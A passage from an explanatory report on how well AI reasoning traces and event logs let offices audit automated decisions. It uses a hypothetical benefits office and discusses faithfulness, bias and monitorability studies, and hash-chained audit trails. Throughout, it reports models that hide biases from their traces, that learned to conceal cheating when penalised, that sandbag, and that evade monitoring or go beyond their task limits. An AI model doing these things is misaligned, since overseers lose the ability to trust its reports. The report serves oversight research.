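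Their strongest evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates the influence that passes through the trace from the influence that bypasses it. Write p(question, trace) for the probability that the model gives the hinted answer when it sees that question and that trace. Then, averaged over questions:

direct effect = p(hinted question, original trace) − p(plain question, original trace)

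indirect effect = p(plain question, trace written under the hint) − p(plain question, original trace)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives the hinted answer a probability of 10% when it sees the plain question and its original trace. The researchers keep the plain question but replace the trace with the one the model wrote after seeing the hint. If the probability rises to 35%, the hint has an indirect effect of 25 percentage points through the trace, even though it appears in neither the question nor the trace. With the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect distinguishable from zero in all three small models and on all three sets of questions. With the metadata hint, most of the influence bypassed the trace, so the trace looks more like a justification added afterwards.

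The model the study used to judge which traces mentioned a hint was inaccurate. It found only 31% of the traces that did, and only 36% of the traces it flagged mentioned one. Some traces counted as not mentioning the hint may therefore have disclosed it. The researchers repeated the deletion and unlearning tests on traces that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions. In two larger models, at least 65% of traces still failed the mention test.

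Zaman and Srivastava are right that silence about a hint doesn't make a trace useless or disconnected from the answer. But an institution has a narrower interest in finding out from the file whether an improper factor influenced the decision. If a claimant's address influences every step of a trace but is never mentioned, the trace still plays a causal role in the decision, yet an auditor reading it would not find the address. They themselves regard the mention test as a useful measure of reporting, which is most of what matters for an office's files.

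### Tests on hiring, loans and medical questions

Few of these experiments involve both the newest models and decisions about people. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) tests GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol on hiring, but it measures their shortlists, not their reasoning. Changing a candidate's demographic details altered the shortlists about as much as rerunning the model did, or less. According to the paper, this instability can hide a bias, so an auditor who finds no clear effect hasn't shown that there is none. Outsiders also have trouble testing the reasoning traces of the leading hosted models because the developers withhold those traces.

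*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful study for an office. It tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4.1 Fast, on hiring, loan approval and university admission. A model read sample applications and suggested factors that might sway a decision. Software then produced two versions of each application that differed in one such factor. The researchers called a factor an unverbalized bias if it shifted decisions in one direction by more than chance and the tested model cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

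In the loan test, adding one sentence about the applicant's religion changed some of Claude Sonnet 4's decisions. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair with identical finances, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. The ratio was real and relevant, so an official who read either file alone would have found nothing odd.

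Most of the effects in hiring were between three and five percentage points. All the unmentioned gender effects across the three tasks favoured women, and all the unmentioned racial or ethnic effects favoured minorities. Two of Google's Gemma models also raised their loan approval rates by 3.3 to 4.8 points when the application used formal language or suggested good English. An office that hears from people writing in a second language should probably test for this effect first.

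Grok 4.1 Fast had fewer unmentioned biases, partly because it readily discussed demographic details. But the method counts a dismissal such as "irrelevant" as a mention, and a model can call a factor irrelevant and still respond to it. The study also casts some doubt on the idea that reasoning models are more open about what influences their answers. On loan decisions, the reasoning model QwQ-32B had as many unmentioned biases as a comparable model without reasoning training.

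The method detected 85% of the biases that the researchers planted by secretly instructing a model to favour certain applicants. It can test only factors that a person or a model has proposed, so it misses some biases. It could also misidentify a bias, because a rewritten application may differ in more than the intended detail. The researchers leave the user to decide whether an unmentioned factor is improper, since some may be legitimate.

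Afolabi and colleagues added a line to each of 100 medical exam questions stating that a particular wrong option was correct. GPT-5 chose that option in 74% of cases, Claude Opus 4.1 in 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 85%. Claude's explanations acknowledged the hint about half the time, while those of the other two models almost never did. These explanations were written for the reader, and the hidden reasoning traces may have acknowledged the hint more often, but most hospitals using such models would have only the explanations.

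### A postcode in the benefits office

Suppose the hypothetical benefits office suspects that its agents treat claimants from one poor district more harshly than others. Its rules on disability allowance are the same everywhere, so a claimant's postcode should make no difference. Searching the traces for postcodes would be quick, but the experiments above suggest it would miss most of any effect the postcode had.

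The office takes 2,000 old claims and makes two copies of each, one with a postcode from the poor district and one with a postcode from a wealthy district. It changes nothing else and drops files in which the new postcode would be implausible given the address of the claimant's doctor. The same version of the agent then decides all 4,000 copies.

In these invented results, the agent refuses 90 claims only under the poor postcode and 30 only under the wealthy one, a net difference of 60 claims out of 2,000, or 3 percentage points. McNemar's test, which Arcuschin and colleagues also use, checks whether chance could explain such an uneven split. It divides the square of the difference between the two counts by their sum, which gives 60²/120 = 30. A result above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time if the postcode had no effect. If 1,000 of the office's 10,000 daily claims come from the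 poor district, about 30 people there lose their allowance every day because of the bias.

The office then reads the traces for the 120 claims on which the decision flipped. Only 12 of them, or 10%, cite the postcode as a reason, well under the 30% limit in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. The office also decides the original files twice, unchanged, and finds that about 30 decisions still flip in each direction. So roughly 60 of the 90 refusals under the poor postcode are due to the postcode, and 30 are noise. The office doesn't know which are which, so it can't tell an individual claimant whether she was refused because of her address.

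The office could stop showing the postcode to the agent. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) proposes something similar for hints, in which software deletes any hint that the explanation doesn't credit and runs the model again. The paper proves that this gives a perfect score on the mention test if the model always gives the same answer to the same input and a second model reliably recognises when an explanation credits the hint. The proof covers hints that the software can identify and delete. In a benefits file, the name of a clinic or an employer may reveal the district just as well as the postcode does, so the office would have to repeat its test after removing the postcode.

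Comparing the paired traces might also show how the postcode affects the decision. The agent accepts a handwritten letter from an employer under the wealthy postcode, but under the poor one it describes the same letter as insufficient evidence and refuses the claim. Neither trace mentions the district, and caution about a handwritten letter is normal in a benefits office. Someone reviewing a live claim would have only one of the two traces, so they could not make this comparison.

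## What a reviewer can detect from an incomplete trace, and why that is declining

A reviewer can sometimes catch a mistake from a trace that omits the reasons for it. The trace in the cleaner's file doesn't include the agent's reason for dropping the idea of back pay, but anyone who knows the office's rule on late wages can see from the remark and the average that the claim needs another look. A reviewer looking for the postcode bias would find no clue, because the district doesn't appear in either trace.

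Monitorability is how well a reviewer can tell from the available record whether a model did a specific thing, such as break a rule. Many researchers now measure it instead of faithfulness. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, argued in 2025 that traces can be informative even when they are unfaithful, and OpenAI has since built a set of tests based on a similar view.

### Why researchers changed the question

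*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains OpenAI's choice with an example from long multiplication. A model that knows 2 × 2 = 4 may skip that step in its trace. The trace is then not fully faithful to the computation, but a reader who also knows this fact can follow it easily. Guan and colleagues consider full faithfulness stricter than a safety check needs, and hard or even impossible to measure. In their account, a trace is inadequate if it lacks the relevant information or the reviewer can't understand it.

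Monitorability therefore depends on the reviewer as well as the model. A new clerk who hasn't learned the rule on late wages would pass the cleaner's file. It also depends on what the reviewer is looking for, since a file may be good evidence about arithmetic but not about bias.

The new question is more useful to auditors than to claimants. An auditor usually has a list of things that must not happen and wants to know whether any of them did. The cleaner wants to know why the office refused her, and a trace may expose the error without explaining the refusal.

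### Three kinds of test and one score

In its December 2025 study, OpenAI used 13 evaluations of three kinds. In intervention tests, which build on the hint experiments, a second model reads the trace and must work out why the behaviour changed. Process tests use problems with few valid solutions, such as a maths problem that only certain theorems will solve. Experts list the possible routes, and the reviewer must identify the one the model took. In outcome-property tests, the reviewer must use the trace or the model's actions to predict a feature of the result that researchers can check independently, such as whether a program cheats on its tests.

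OpenAI's score, g-mean², combines the reviewer's recall (the share of real violations it flags) with its false-positive rate (the share of proper cases it wrongly flags):

g-mean² = recall × (1 − false-positive rate)

A reviewer that flags 80% of violations and 10% of proper cases scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags every file has perfect recall but scores zero.

Intervention tests need a correction, because the model might have behaved the same way without the change. Suppose the invented benefits office runs one borderline claim 30 times with a wealthy postcode and 30 times with a poor one. The agent refuses it 12 times under the wealthy postcode and 24 times under the poor one, so the refusal rate rises from p₀ = 40% to p₁ = 80%. The postcode then accounts for at least this share of the refusals under the poor postcode:

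Suppose the invented benefits office runs one borderline claim 30 times with a wealthy postcode and 30 times with a poor one. The agent refuses it 12 times with the wealthy postcode and 24 times with the poor one. The postcode then accounts for at least 12 of those 24 refusals, or 50%. If a reviewer attributes only three of the 24, or 12.5%, to the postcode, the score is 12.5 / 50 = 0.25.

Chance alone can produce a small difference between two sets of runs. If the agent had refused 12 times in one set and 14 in the other, the postcode might have had no influence, and a reviewer who saw no sign of it would be marked down for missing an effect that didn't exist. Guan and colleagues now use 18 of the 30 runs in each set to decide whether an effect is large enough to count, and the other 12 to calculate the score. Using the same runs for both would favour cases in which chance had exaggerated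 the effect.

This correction changed one of OpenAI's own findings. In a test of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, monitorability had appeared to drop late in a training run. By then, the model had largely stopped sandbagging, so reviewers had little left to detect.

### What the trace adds, and what longer reasoning costs

OpenAI found that, in almost every setting, reviewers did substantially better with the trace than with only the model's actions and final answers. In the cleaner's claim, for example, the agent opened the payroll database and entered a refusal. It would have taken the same actions if it had examined the March payment and established that it was ordinary pay, so a reviewer could not tell from the actions alone that it had not done so.

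The advantage has exceptions. Monitorability was very low on Scruples, a test of whether a reviewer can detect a model's attempts to please the user. This fits the hint experiments, in which models often did not mention social pressure. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an AI reviewer in a later test by the UK's AI Security Institute missed more violations when it saw both the traces and the actions than when it saw only the actions.

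Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. To separate the effect of reasoning length from that of model size, OpenAI trained a series of models, the largest with about a hundred times as much pretraining computation as the smallest, and compared them at equal levels of ability. A small model that reasoned at length could match a large model that reasoned briefly, and a reviewer could learn more from the small model's trace. A larger network does more computation for each token, so it can do more reasoning without writing it down. Using the small model requires extra computation or a slight loss of ability, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax".

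An example with invented numbers shows how large the tax might be for the benefits office. Computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so a model with 400 billion parameters that writes 2,000 tokens on a claim does about 800 trillion units of work. A model with 100 billion parameters that needs 12,000 tokens for the same claim does about 1,200 trillion, which is 50% more. The office would also wait longer for each decision, and its reviewers would have six times as much text to read.

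The size of the tax in practice is uncertain. OpenAI trained each model only once, and its medium-sized model didn't fit the trend. OpenAI also measured ability on maths, science and coding, where longer reasoning often produces a better answer. Extra reasoning may help less in deciding a claim that depends on whether a doctor's letter is convincing.

### A rapid rise in control over the trace

A reasoning trace is weaker evidence if the model can control what it writes there. Controllability is how well a model can change the content or style of its trace when told to. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes a March 2026 test of 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task paired an ordinary exam, coding or tool-use problem with an instruction about the trace, such as to write only in lower case or to avoid a word that the problem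 made hard to avoid. The instructions were harmless, but a model that can't follow them probably can't alter its trace to mislead a reviewer either.

No current frontier model in the test followed instructions about its reasoning trace more than 15.4% of the time. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that most models stayed below 10% for traces but complied 37.8% to 69.3% of the time in their answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, complied in 2.7% of its traces and 61.9% of its answers. GPT-5.2 was told to avoid the word "XOR" but used it several times, noted the slip in its trace, and then used it four more times.

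The models had less control over their traces when they reasoned for longer, and only slightly more when researchers told them that someone was monitoring the traces. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk for now, but added that nobody yet knew why it was so low or whether it would stay low in more capable models.

The rate at which models followed the instructions rose within six months. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that OpenAI published results in September for traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens. GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instructions in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and the new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, in 60.9%.

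These figures can be compared with each other but not with every figure from March. For example, OpenAI's 0.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking is for traces of 10,000 characters, which are probably about twice as long. The agents in the invented office write roughly ten times as much as the models did in the September comparison, so their controllability might be much lower than Astra's. The office would have to test its own open-weight model to find out.

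A model that can rewrite its trace on request won't necessarily do so unasked, but there is also more direct evidence that reviewers can detect less. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its trace. According to The Stack, OpenAI also found shorter traces that omit or weaken the evidence a reviewer needs, and more traces that are empty or nearly empty. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, cites OpenAI's system card in reporting that GPT-6 Astra sometimes evaded monitoring when testers told it to, and that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, did so more successfully in some tests.

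The decline has limits. OpenAI has seen no sign that Astra conceals reasoning in innocent-looking text, so hard tasks that require a lot of written working should still be difficult to hide. Astra's traces are also sometimes informative. According to Financial Express, the AI Security Institute found that in simulated security tests the model often recognised the limits of its task in its reasoning and then went beyond them.

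OpenAI considers Astra better behaved than its predecessor, partly because Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of 54,000 coding tasks. OpenAI assigned those flags by judging the model's reasoning trace, so a model that wrote less incriminating text would receive fewer flags even if its behaviour hadn't changed.

Astra also did better in tests of what the models did rather than what they wrote. In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a warning or an access restriction in 64% of runs, compared with 19% for Astra. Astra's behaviour probably improved, but the halved flag count is a poor measure of how much.

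### Why models now write down less

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* (10 November 2026) examines how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data affect monitorability. It measures monitorability indirectly, through controllability and through how well a model solves problems without written reasoning, since a model that can do more without writing depends less on a trace.

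Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and perplexity measures how well it does so. Suppose a model assigns the probabilities q₁, q₂, …, q_N to the N tokens that actually come next in a passage. Then

perplexity = exp(−(log q₁ + log q₂ + … + log q_N) / N)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing blindly among eight candidates. Lower perplexity means better prediction. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining reason better without a trace, and *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation.

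A change in how models improve may explain the timing of this decline. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that OpenAI's published figures show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then a large improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2. The comparison is rough because OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens over the period and tested them on a small amount of text. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, most progress came from later training, including the training that taught models to reason in writing, so readable traces were a by-product of the main way models improved. Pretraining has been improving again since GPT-5.3, and that kind of progress reduces what a reviewer can detect from a trace.

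If pretraining is a large part of the cause, developers will find that cause hard to remove, because they train new models largely to lower perplexity.

OpenAI also found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can raise controllability. Earlier results on reinforcement learning suggested the opposite. In the March study, the controllability of a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, fell more than tenfold as it trained on maths problems. In December, OpenAI reported that two large training runs had not materially harmed monitorability and had improved it in the early steps. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) likewise describes how monitorability can arise spontaneously from training on checkable problems.

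The difference may come from what the training rewards. Rewarding only correct sums does not train a model to follow instructions about the style of its working, but rewarding it for following many kinds of instruction might teach a habit that spreads to the trace. Training on model-generated data could have a similar effect if developers select or rewrite the examples for style. Both explanations are guesses, and an office choosing a model would learn more from its measured controllability than from knowing that the developer used reinforcement learning.

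OpenAI calls its two measures imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent. Inc. Russia reports that, in the study, models with more control over their traces were not always better at evading monitoring. It also notes that long reasoning is expensive for a company that handles millions of requests. A benefits office would also be tempted to save money by using shorter traces.

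### How much recurrent depth contributes

Recurrent depth, or looping, sends the result of a transformer's calculation back through some or all of its layers before the model writes the next token. If a network runs all its L layers T times for each token, the maximum number of sequential steps with n tokens of working rises from (n + 1) × L to (n + 1) × L × T. The 100-layer network that needed 50 tokens of working to reach 5,100 steps would need only 25 if it ran its layers twice for each token.

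Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that OpenAI introduced recurrent depth with Astra. It cites an independent test in which Astra had 8.6 times better odds of completing a reasoning task without a trace than the next best model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Critics worry more about Astra's successors, because if a little recurrent depth makes a model cheaper and more capable, developers will be tempted to use more of it, and traces may become sparser with each new model.

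OpenAI said it was confident that architectural changes had not caused the drop in Astra's monitorability, according to The Stack. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the depth of computation in its current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. By the formula above, doubling the depth would still roughly halve the written working a long calculation needs. But depth has no obvious connection with a model's ability to follow instructions about its trace, so it does little to explain the jump in controllability from 16.1% to 60.9%.

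OpenAI's November study found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a trace. This complicates the company's position but doesn't contradict the September statement, because an architecture could make unwritten reasoning easier without being the reason incriminating details disappeared from Astra's traces. Outsiders can't determine whether it was the reason, since they can't switch off the looping in Astra or read its raw traces.

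Wang and colleagues varied the number of looped passes in Ouro, a family of small open models. They gave the models problems in which the user's guess was correct and told them not to reveal what had determined their answer. A second model judged whether the trace attributed the answer to the guess. When the researchers raised the number of passes from four to eight, the monitorability score of the 1.4-billion-parameter model fell.

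| Type of problem | Four passes | Eight passes |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

The models' success rates changed too little to explain the decline. But monitorability stayed roughly the same on the other five types of task. Wang and colleagues also compared looped models with ordinary models of similar size or depth and found no evidence that the looped ones were systematically harder to monitor. The looped and ordinary models also differed in data and training, so this comparison could easily miss an effect.

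Recurrent depth therefore probably contributes somewhat to the decline, mainly on problems short enough for the model to solve without writing out the steps, but there is little evidence that it is the main cause. A stronger reason for concern is that a later model with 100 layers and eight passes could take 800 sequential steps before writing anything. Such a model might work out the cleaner's back pay without putting any dates in the trace.

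### How grading a trace changes it

Developers can also damage traces by grading them. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, software scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. If the developer scores the final result but also deducts marks for suspicious sentences in the trace, a model that breaks a rule and writes about it scores badly, while one that breaks the rule without mentioning it can score as well as one that obeys it. Training then reinforces the unmentioned violation along with the good behaviour.

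The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private* describes an OpenAI experiment from March 2025. Models that cheated on coding tasks often wrote phrases such as "Let's hack" in their traces. When researchers penalised a model for such thoughts, it soon learned to hide its intentions and continued to cheat.

A small amount of grading may do less harm. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded traces while training several models, including GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear reduction in monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* broadly agrees, and estimates that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the extra concern its author would otherwise have had about deploying the models.

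An office that never trains a model can apply similar pressure when it chooses one. Suppose the invented office tests two versions of its agent on 10,000 old claims. Version A mishandles late wages in 200 of them, and its traces show the mistake 80% of the time, so reviewers flag 160 claims. Version B mishandles 300, but its traces show the mistake only 40% of the time, so reviewers flag 120. If the office picks the version with fewer flags, it will choose B. If suppliers know that offices choose this way, they have a reason to build more models like B.

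With a highly controllable model, the office could change the trace without any training. A manager might add a sensible-looking instruction telling the agent not to speculate in its reasoning about facts that are not in the file. The remark about back pay is such a speculation, so it could disappear from the cleaner's trace while the refusal stayed the same. The reviewer would then lose the only clue that something was wrong.

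Appeals already give an office a reason to want tidier traces. Making the trace the official record of the decision would strengthen that reason, and the trace could gradually become a second decision letter. An office could avoid some of this by giving its official reasons in the letter and using the trace only to investigate. It would also need to test new versions of the system on claims with known correct answers, so that it doesn't mistake a drop in flags for a drop in errors.

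### Proposals to preserve the trace

The simplest proposal is to keep traces out of training rewards. Guan and colleagues write that OpenAI aims to avoid putting strong optimization pressure directly on traces, and the accidental grading shows that even a company with such a policy needs checks to enforce it. The policy is worth keeping, but it addresses only part of the problem, because lower perplexity and deeper networks reduce the need for written reasoning whether or not anyone grades it. Astra became harder to monitor under this policy.

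Korbak and colleagues recommend more broadly that developers consider how each development decision affects monitorability, including decisions about architecture and pretraining as well as rewards. A developer could reject a more efficient design because it made traces too sparse, but this would put it at a disadvantage unless its competitors did the same.

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) propose adding a training stage that rewards informative traces. The reward uses mutual information, which measures how much reading the trace helps someone predict the model's output. If a reader would give a refusal a probability of 50% from the claim alone and 90% after reading the trace, the trace was informative. The method needs no reviewer to label good and bad traces, so the model isn't learning to satisfy a particular reviewer. They tested it on three models whose traces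 had become less monitorable, for example through training for brevity, and monitorability improved in all three.

A trace can predict the output very well and still omit the improper reason for it, which is a weakness for an institution. In the postcode example, the agent called a handwritten letter insufficient evidence and refused the claim. Anyone who read that trace would have expected a refusal, so the trace might earn a high reward without mentioning the district. Bakker and Anwar report that their method helped reviewers predict unsafe responses, including in models whose traces nobody had degraded, but this doesn't establish whether it would also expose a hidden bias.

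Other proposals would let outsiders follow the decline. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers create and publish standard monitorability evaluations. OpenAI has released much of its test suite, and Guan and colleagues say the company has added results to its reports on several older models so that readers can compare them. OpenAI has also published how perplexity relates to the length of task its models can do without a trace, and draganover wants every leading developer to do the same.

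*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* asks developers to disclose four indicators: how natural the trace's language is, how faithful the trace is, how well a reviewer detects misbehaviour, and how much having the trace improves monitoring. The last would be especially useful to an office deciding whether to pay for long traces. The paper audited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found that none disclosed all four.

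The same paper also recommends giving third parties access to traces, because outsiders who see only published scores depend on the developer's own tests. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have a team of six inside the company for four months, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will assess the claim, among others, that reviewers could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert OpenAI's safeguards.

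OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

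Other outsiders have had narrower access. OpenAI temporarily asked the UK's AI Security Institute to process full traces only with OpenAI's own models. The institute says this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare, according to Exame.

Relations between developers and assessors can also be disputed. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had pressed for industry-wide commitments to preserve monitorability. One of them, Tomek Korbak, says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, and that communicating with METR was part of his job. OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. Understanding AI, which reports both accounts, points out that the remaining employees can't tell which is right and may hesitate to raise their own concerns.

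An office with an open-weight model can do some of this testing itself. Suppose the invented office collects 200 old claims on which its current agent and a proposed replacement both mishandle late wages, and 200 that both decide correctly. It gives a reviewer each agent's traces without the correct answers. In the current agent's traces, the reviewer finds 150 of the mistakes and wrongly flags 20 of the correct decisions, for a g-mean² of 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675. In the replacement's traces, the reviewer finds only 90 mistakes and again wrongly flags 20 correct decisions, so the score falls to 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405. The office may still want the replacement if it makes fewer mistakes overall, but it will have to find more of the remaining mistakes without relying on the trace.

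## Event logs and provenance records: what they hold and what they prove

An event log depends much less on what the model writes than a trace does. In the invented benefits office, the software that carries out an agent's tool calls can also record each call's time, request and result. A newer model might leave back pay out of its trace, but it would still have to query the payroll database to get the cleaner's earnings, and the query would appear in the log.

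Auditability is the principle that authorised people can reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did, while it works and afterwards. The agent's developer has to build the logging, and the office that uses the agent has to configure and protect it. When several agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating software has to keep their logs consistent.

### The fields of a log entry

A log entry needs about eight fields for a stranger to be able to tell what happened, who did it and on whose authority. The table below shows these fields for three of the six tool calls in the cleaner's claim, with invented details.

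| Field | Earnings lookup | Refusal | Letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 July, 10:42:07 | 14 July, 10:44:31 | 14 July, 10:44:58 |
| Actor | Claims agent, run 5518 | Claims agent, run 5518 | Claims agent, run 5518 |
| Authority | May read payroll data for open claims | May decide allowance claims | May send standard letters |
| Input | Claim number, January to June | Average of $1,050, limit of $1,000 | Refusal, two-sentence reason |
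| Tool call | Query payroll database | Enter decision | Send letter |
| Result | $1,550 for March, $950 for each other month | Claim refused | Letter sent |
| Approval | None needed | No individual approval; general order of 2 June | No individual approval; general order of 2 June |
| Model version | Version 3.1, instructions of 2 June | Version 3.1, instructions of 2 June | Version 3.1, instructions of 2 June |

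The man who took the cleaner's call can learn things from these entries that the letter left out. The agent received the March figure and used an average that included all of it. No official approved this refusal, but the head of claims signed an order on 2 June that lets the agent refuse claims by itself, so the man's supervisor knows whom to ask. The entries don't show why the agent dropped the idea of back pay.

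Many logs would hold less than this. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that records a database call but omits the query and the data returned. The paper therefore measures coverage, the share of relevant actions that appear in a log, separately from fidelity, the share of necessary fields kept for each action. If the office logged all six tool calls in the claim but kept only three of the eight necessary fields (time, actor and tool call), coverage would be 100% and fidelity 37.5%. An auditor would know that the agent looked up the cleaner's earnings but not what it found.

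*From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) describes a design in which software makes one log entry before each action and another when the action succeeds or fails. If the system crashes halfway through sending a letter, the unmatched first entry shows that something is missing. Yu also recommends linking each entry to the request that triggered it and to the agent's reasoning, which would let an official go straight from the refusal to the relevant part of the trace.

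### How a hash chain exposes a change

Anyone with the right password can edit an ordinary log. A manager who expects an inquiry could add an official's name to the approval field, and a refusal would then look as if somebody had checked it. A hash chain makes such a change detectable.

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and a change of one letter gives a completely different one. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces fingerprints of 64 characters, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one. In a hash chain, each fingerprint covers the new entry together with the previous fingerprint:

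h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

Here H is the hash function and h(i) is the fingerprint of entry i. The first entry has no predecessor, so the software starts from a fixed value.

A toy version with small numbers shows how this works. Let the three entries in the table be 1,550 for the March payment, 0 for the staff number of the official who approved the refusal (since nobody did), and 30 for the number of days the cleaner has to appeal. The toy function multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the new entry, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. Starting from 1, it gives:

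h(1) = remainder of (7 × 1 + 1,550) ÷ 97 = 5

h(2) = remainder of (7 × 5 + 0) ÷ 97 = 35

h(3) = remainder of (7 × 35 + 30) ÷ 97 = 81

The manager now changes the 0 to 417, the staff number of an official who never saw the claim. An auditor who recalculates the chain gets 64 for the second entry, but the log has 35. If the manager overwrites the 35 with 64, the mismatch moves to the third entry, where the auditor gets 90 and the log has 81.

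The manager can escape detection by recalculating every fingerprint from the altered entry to the end of the log. This is easy because the function is public and a computer can recalculate months of entries in minutes. With the new fingerprints, 64 and 90, in place, the forged log is a valid chain. A hash chain kept only in the office therefore protects against careless or partial tampering, but not against someone who controls the whole log.

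The remedy is to send the newest fingerprint to somebody the office doesn't control, such as a court or a national audit office. If that outsider received 81 on the evening of 14 July, a log that now gives 90 at the same point can't be the original. The outsider needs only this one short value, which covers every earlier entry and contains no readable information about the claimants. If the office sends it only once a day, the manager could still alter an entry made at 10:44 until the fingerprint goes out that evening. An office that expects disputes about single decisions might send one every few minutes.

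The outside copy also reveals whether someone has cut off the end of the log. If the manager deletes the third entry, the first two still form a valid chain. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* claims that an auditor can confirm that nobody has truncated the chain by recalculating it, but this works for the newest entries only if the auditor knows from another source where the chain should end.

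Nian and colleagues rank log protection on four levels, from weakest to strongest: no protection, append-only storage, a hash chain, and signed entries. A digital signature shows an outsider which key signed an entry, so a payroll supplier can't later disown the figures it signed. But an office that holds its own signing key can rewrite its log and sign it again, so even at the highest level it would still need to store the log's fingerprints elsewhere.

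### One trail for the system and another for the agent

Some of the facts behind a refusal, such as which instructions the agent had that week and who approved them, apply to thousands of claims at once. The *Audit Trails* paper, by Victor Ojewale, Harini Suresh and Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, mainly describes a design for recording such facts.

The design has three parts, called capture, store and use. The capture part consists of small pieces of software, attached to existing tools, that report events such as the start of further training, the result of an evaluation or a change to the instructions. The store keeps these reports in a hash chain. The use part lets an auditor verify the chain, select all entries about one model or installation, and compare two periods.

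More unusually, people's decisions go into the same chain. When an official approves a model, waives a normal check or vouches for a dataset, they enter their name, the reason, the scope and any conditions into a short program. The order of 2 June would then be an entry in the chain, with the head of claims as its owner. An agency can also add rules that software can check, for instance that no new version may go into service without an earlier approval entry.

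Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source version of the audit trail, which they say needs few changes to existing software. This is some evidence that an office could build one without much work. They illustrate its value with two imagined cases: a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage, and a hospital whose note-writing assistant may have contributed to delayed follow-ups. They list testing whether the trail helps investigators reach better or faster conclusions as future work, so there is no evidence yet that it changes the outcome of an inquiry.

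In the cleaner's case, the trail would show whether refusals of people with back pay began after the instructions changed on 2 June. It would show much less about what happened between 10:42 and 10:45 on 14 July. Nian and colleagues point out that the trail records events in a model's lifecycle, from training to monitoring, but not an agent's tool calls, failed attempts or handovers to other agents.

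Their own proposal starts from what an auditor needs to reach a verdict on a single action. The auditor must be able to recover the action, see the stage of work it belonged to, decide whether it complied with a given rule, trace who was responsible, and rule out later changes to the record. They argue informally that a verdict is incomplete or untrustworthy if any of these is missing, and acknowledge that they have no formal proof that the list is complete.

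Event logs can easily leave out stages of work. In an example from Nian and colleagues, an agent reads customer records and then sends an email. The log shows both actions, but not that a policy check blocked the agent's first draft and a person approved the second. An auditor can't tell from such a log whether the agent worked normally or got around the block. When a stage is missing, the auditor also can't tell whether it never happened or the software failed to record it. Explicitly logging the start and end of each stage might help, though Nian and colleagues regard this as an open problem.

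They also show that a rule becomes undecidable if the log lacks a field the rule needs. The office must count the cleaner's wages in the month she earned them, but the payroll entry contains only the month in which her employer paid them. Nobody can establish from this log whether the agent followed the rule, however long the office keeps the entries. Before an office designs its log, it should therefore check that the log will include every field its rules need.

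Even then, the method works only for rules that software can check, such as a ban on sending a refusal before the agent has opened the medical report. It can't determine whether the agent gave the report proper weight.

### What a protected log costs

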